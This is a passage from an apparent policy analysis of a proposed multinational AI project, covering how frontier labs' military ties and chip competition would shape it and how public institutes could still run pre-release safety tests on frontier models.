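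Anthropic is a partial exception. The Pentagon has pushed it out of military work in their dispute, so it has less to lose there than its competitors and can more easily favor joining. But its ability to join is still limited because it sells to US civilian agencies and has to obey the same export rules.

If Washington led the project, as Forethought proposes, the companies' military ties would not keep them from taking part, but those ties would worry the other members. A Dutch admiral, for example, would be relying on a developer whose engineers also worked in American military headquarters, and he might reasonably wonder whose requests the developer would handle first when both navies wanted a fix.

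Without the leading firms, the project would probably train a model that trailed theirs, perhaps by as much as Mistral's does. Nearly all the pressure to race would remain. The American companies would keep competing with each other, the United States and China would still fear each other's progress, and all of them would have one more competitor for staff and chips. The project would bid for chips against companies with far more money, and most of the chips would come from Nvidia, which has its own agreement with the Pentagon.

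The project could still ease allies' fear of dependence if its model were good enough for translation, office work and ordinary logistics. It might also recruit researchers who don't want to work for a military supplier. These effects would be useful to Europe or Japan but would give the leaders little reason to slow down.

The firms' absence would hurt safety research less than training, because a public body can study frontier models without building one. The British institute tests both open and closed models and was among the outside evaluators that examined Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times. That access depends on the developer's consent, and Anthropic reportedly skipped the institute's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1 earlier this autumn. Governments that keep their companies out of a joint project could still require them to submit to its tests, which would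 burden the companies far less than sharing their weights.
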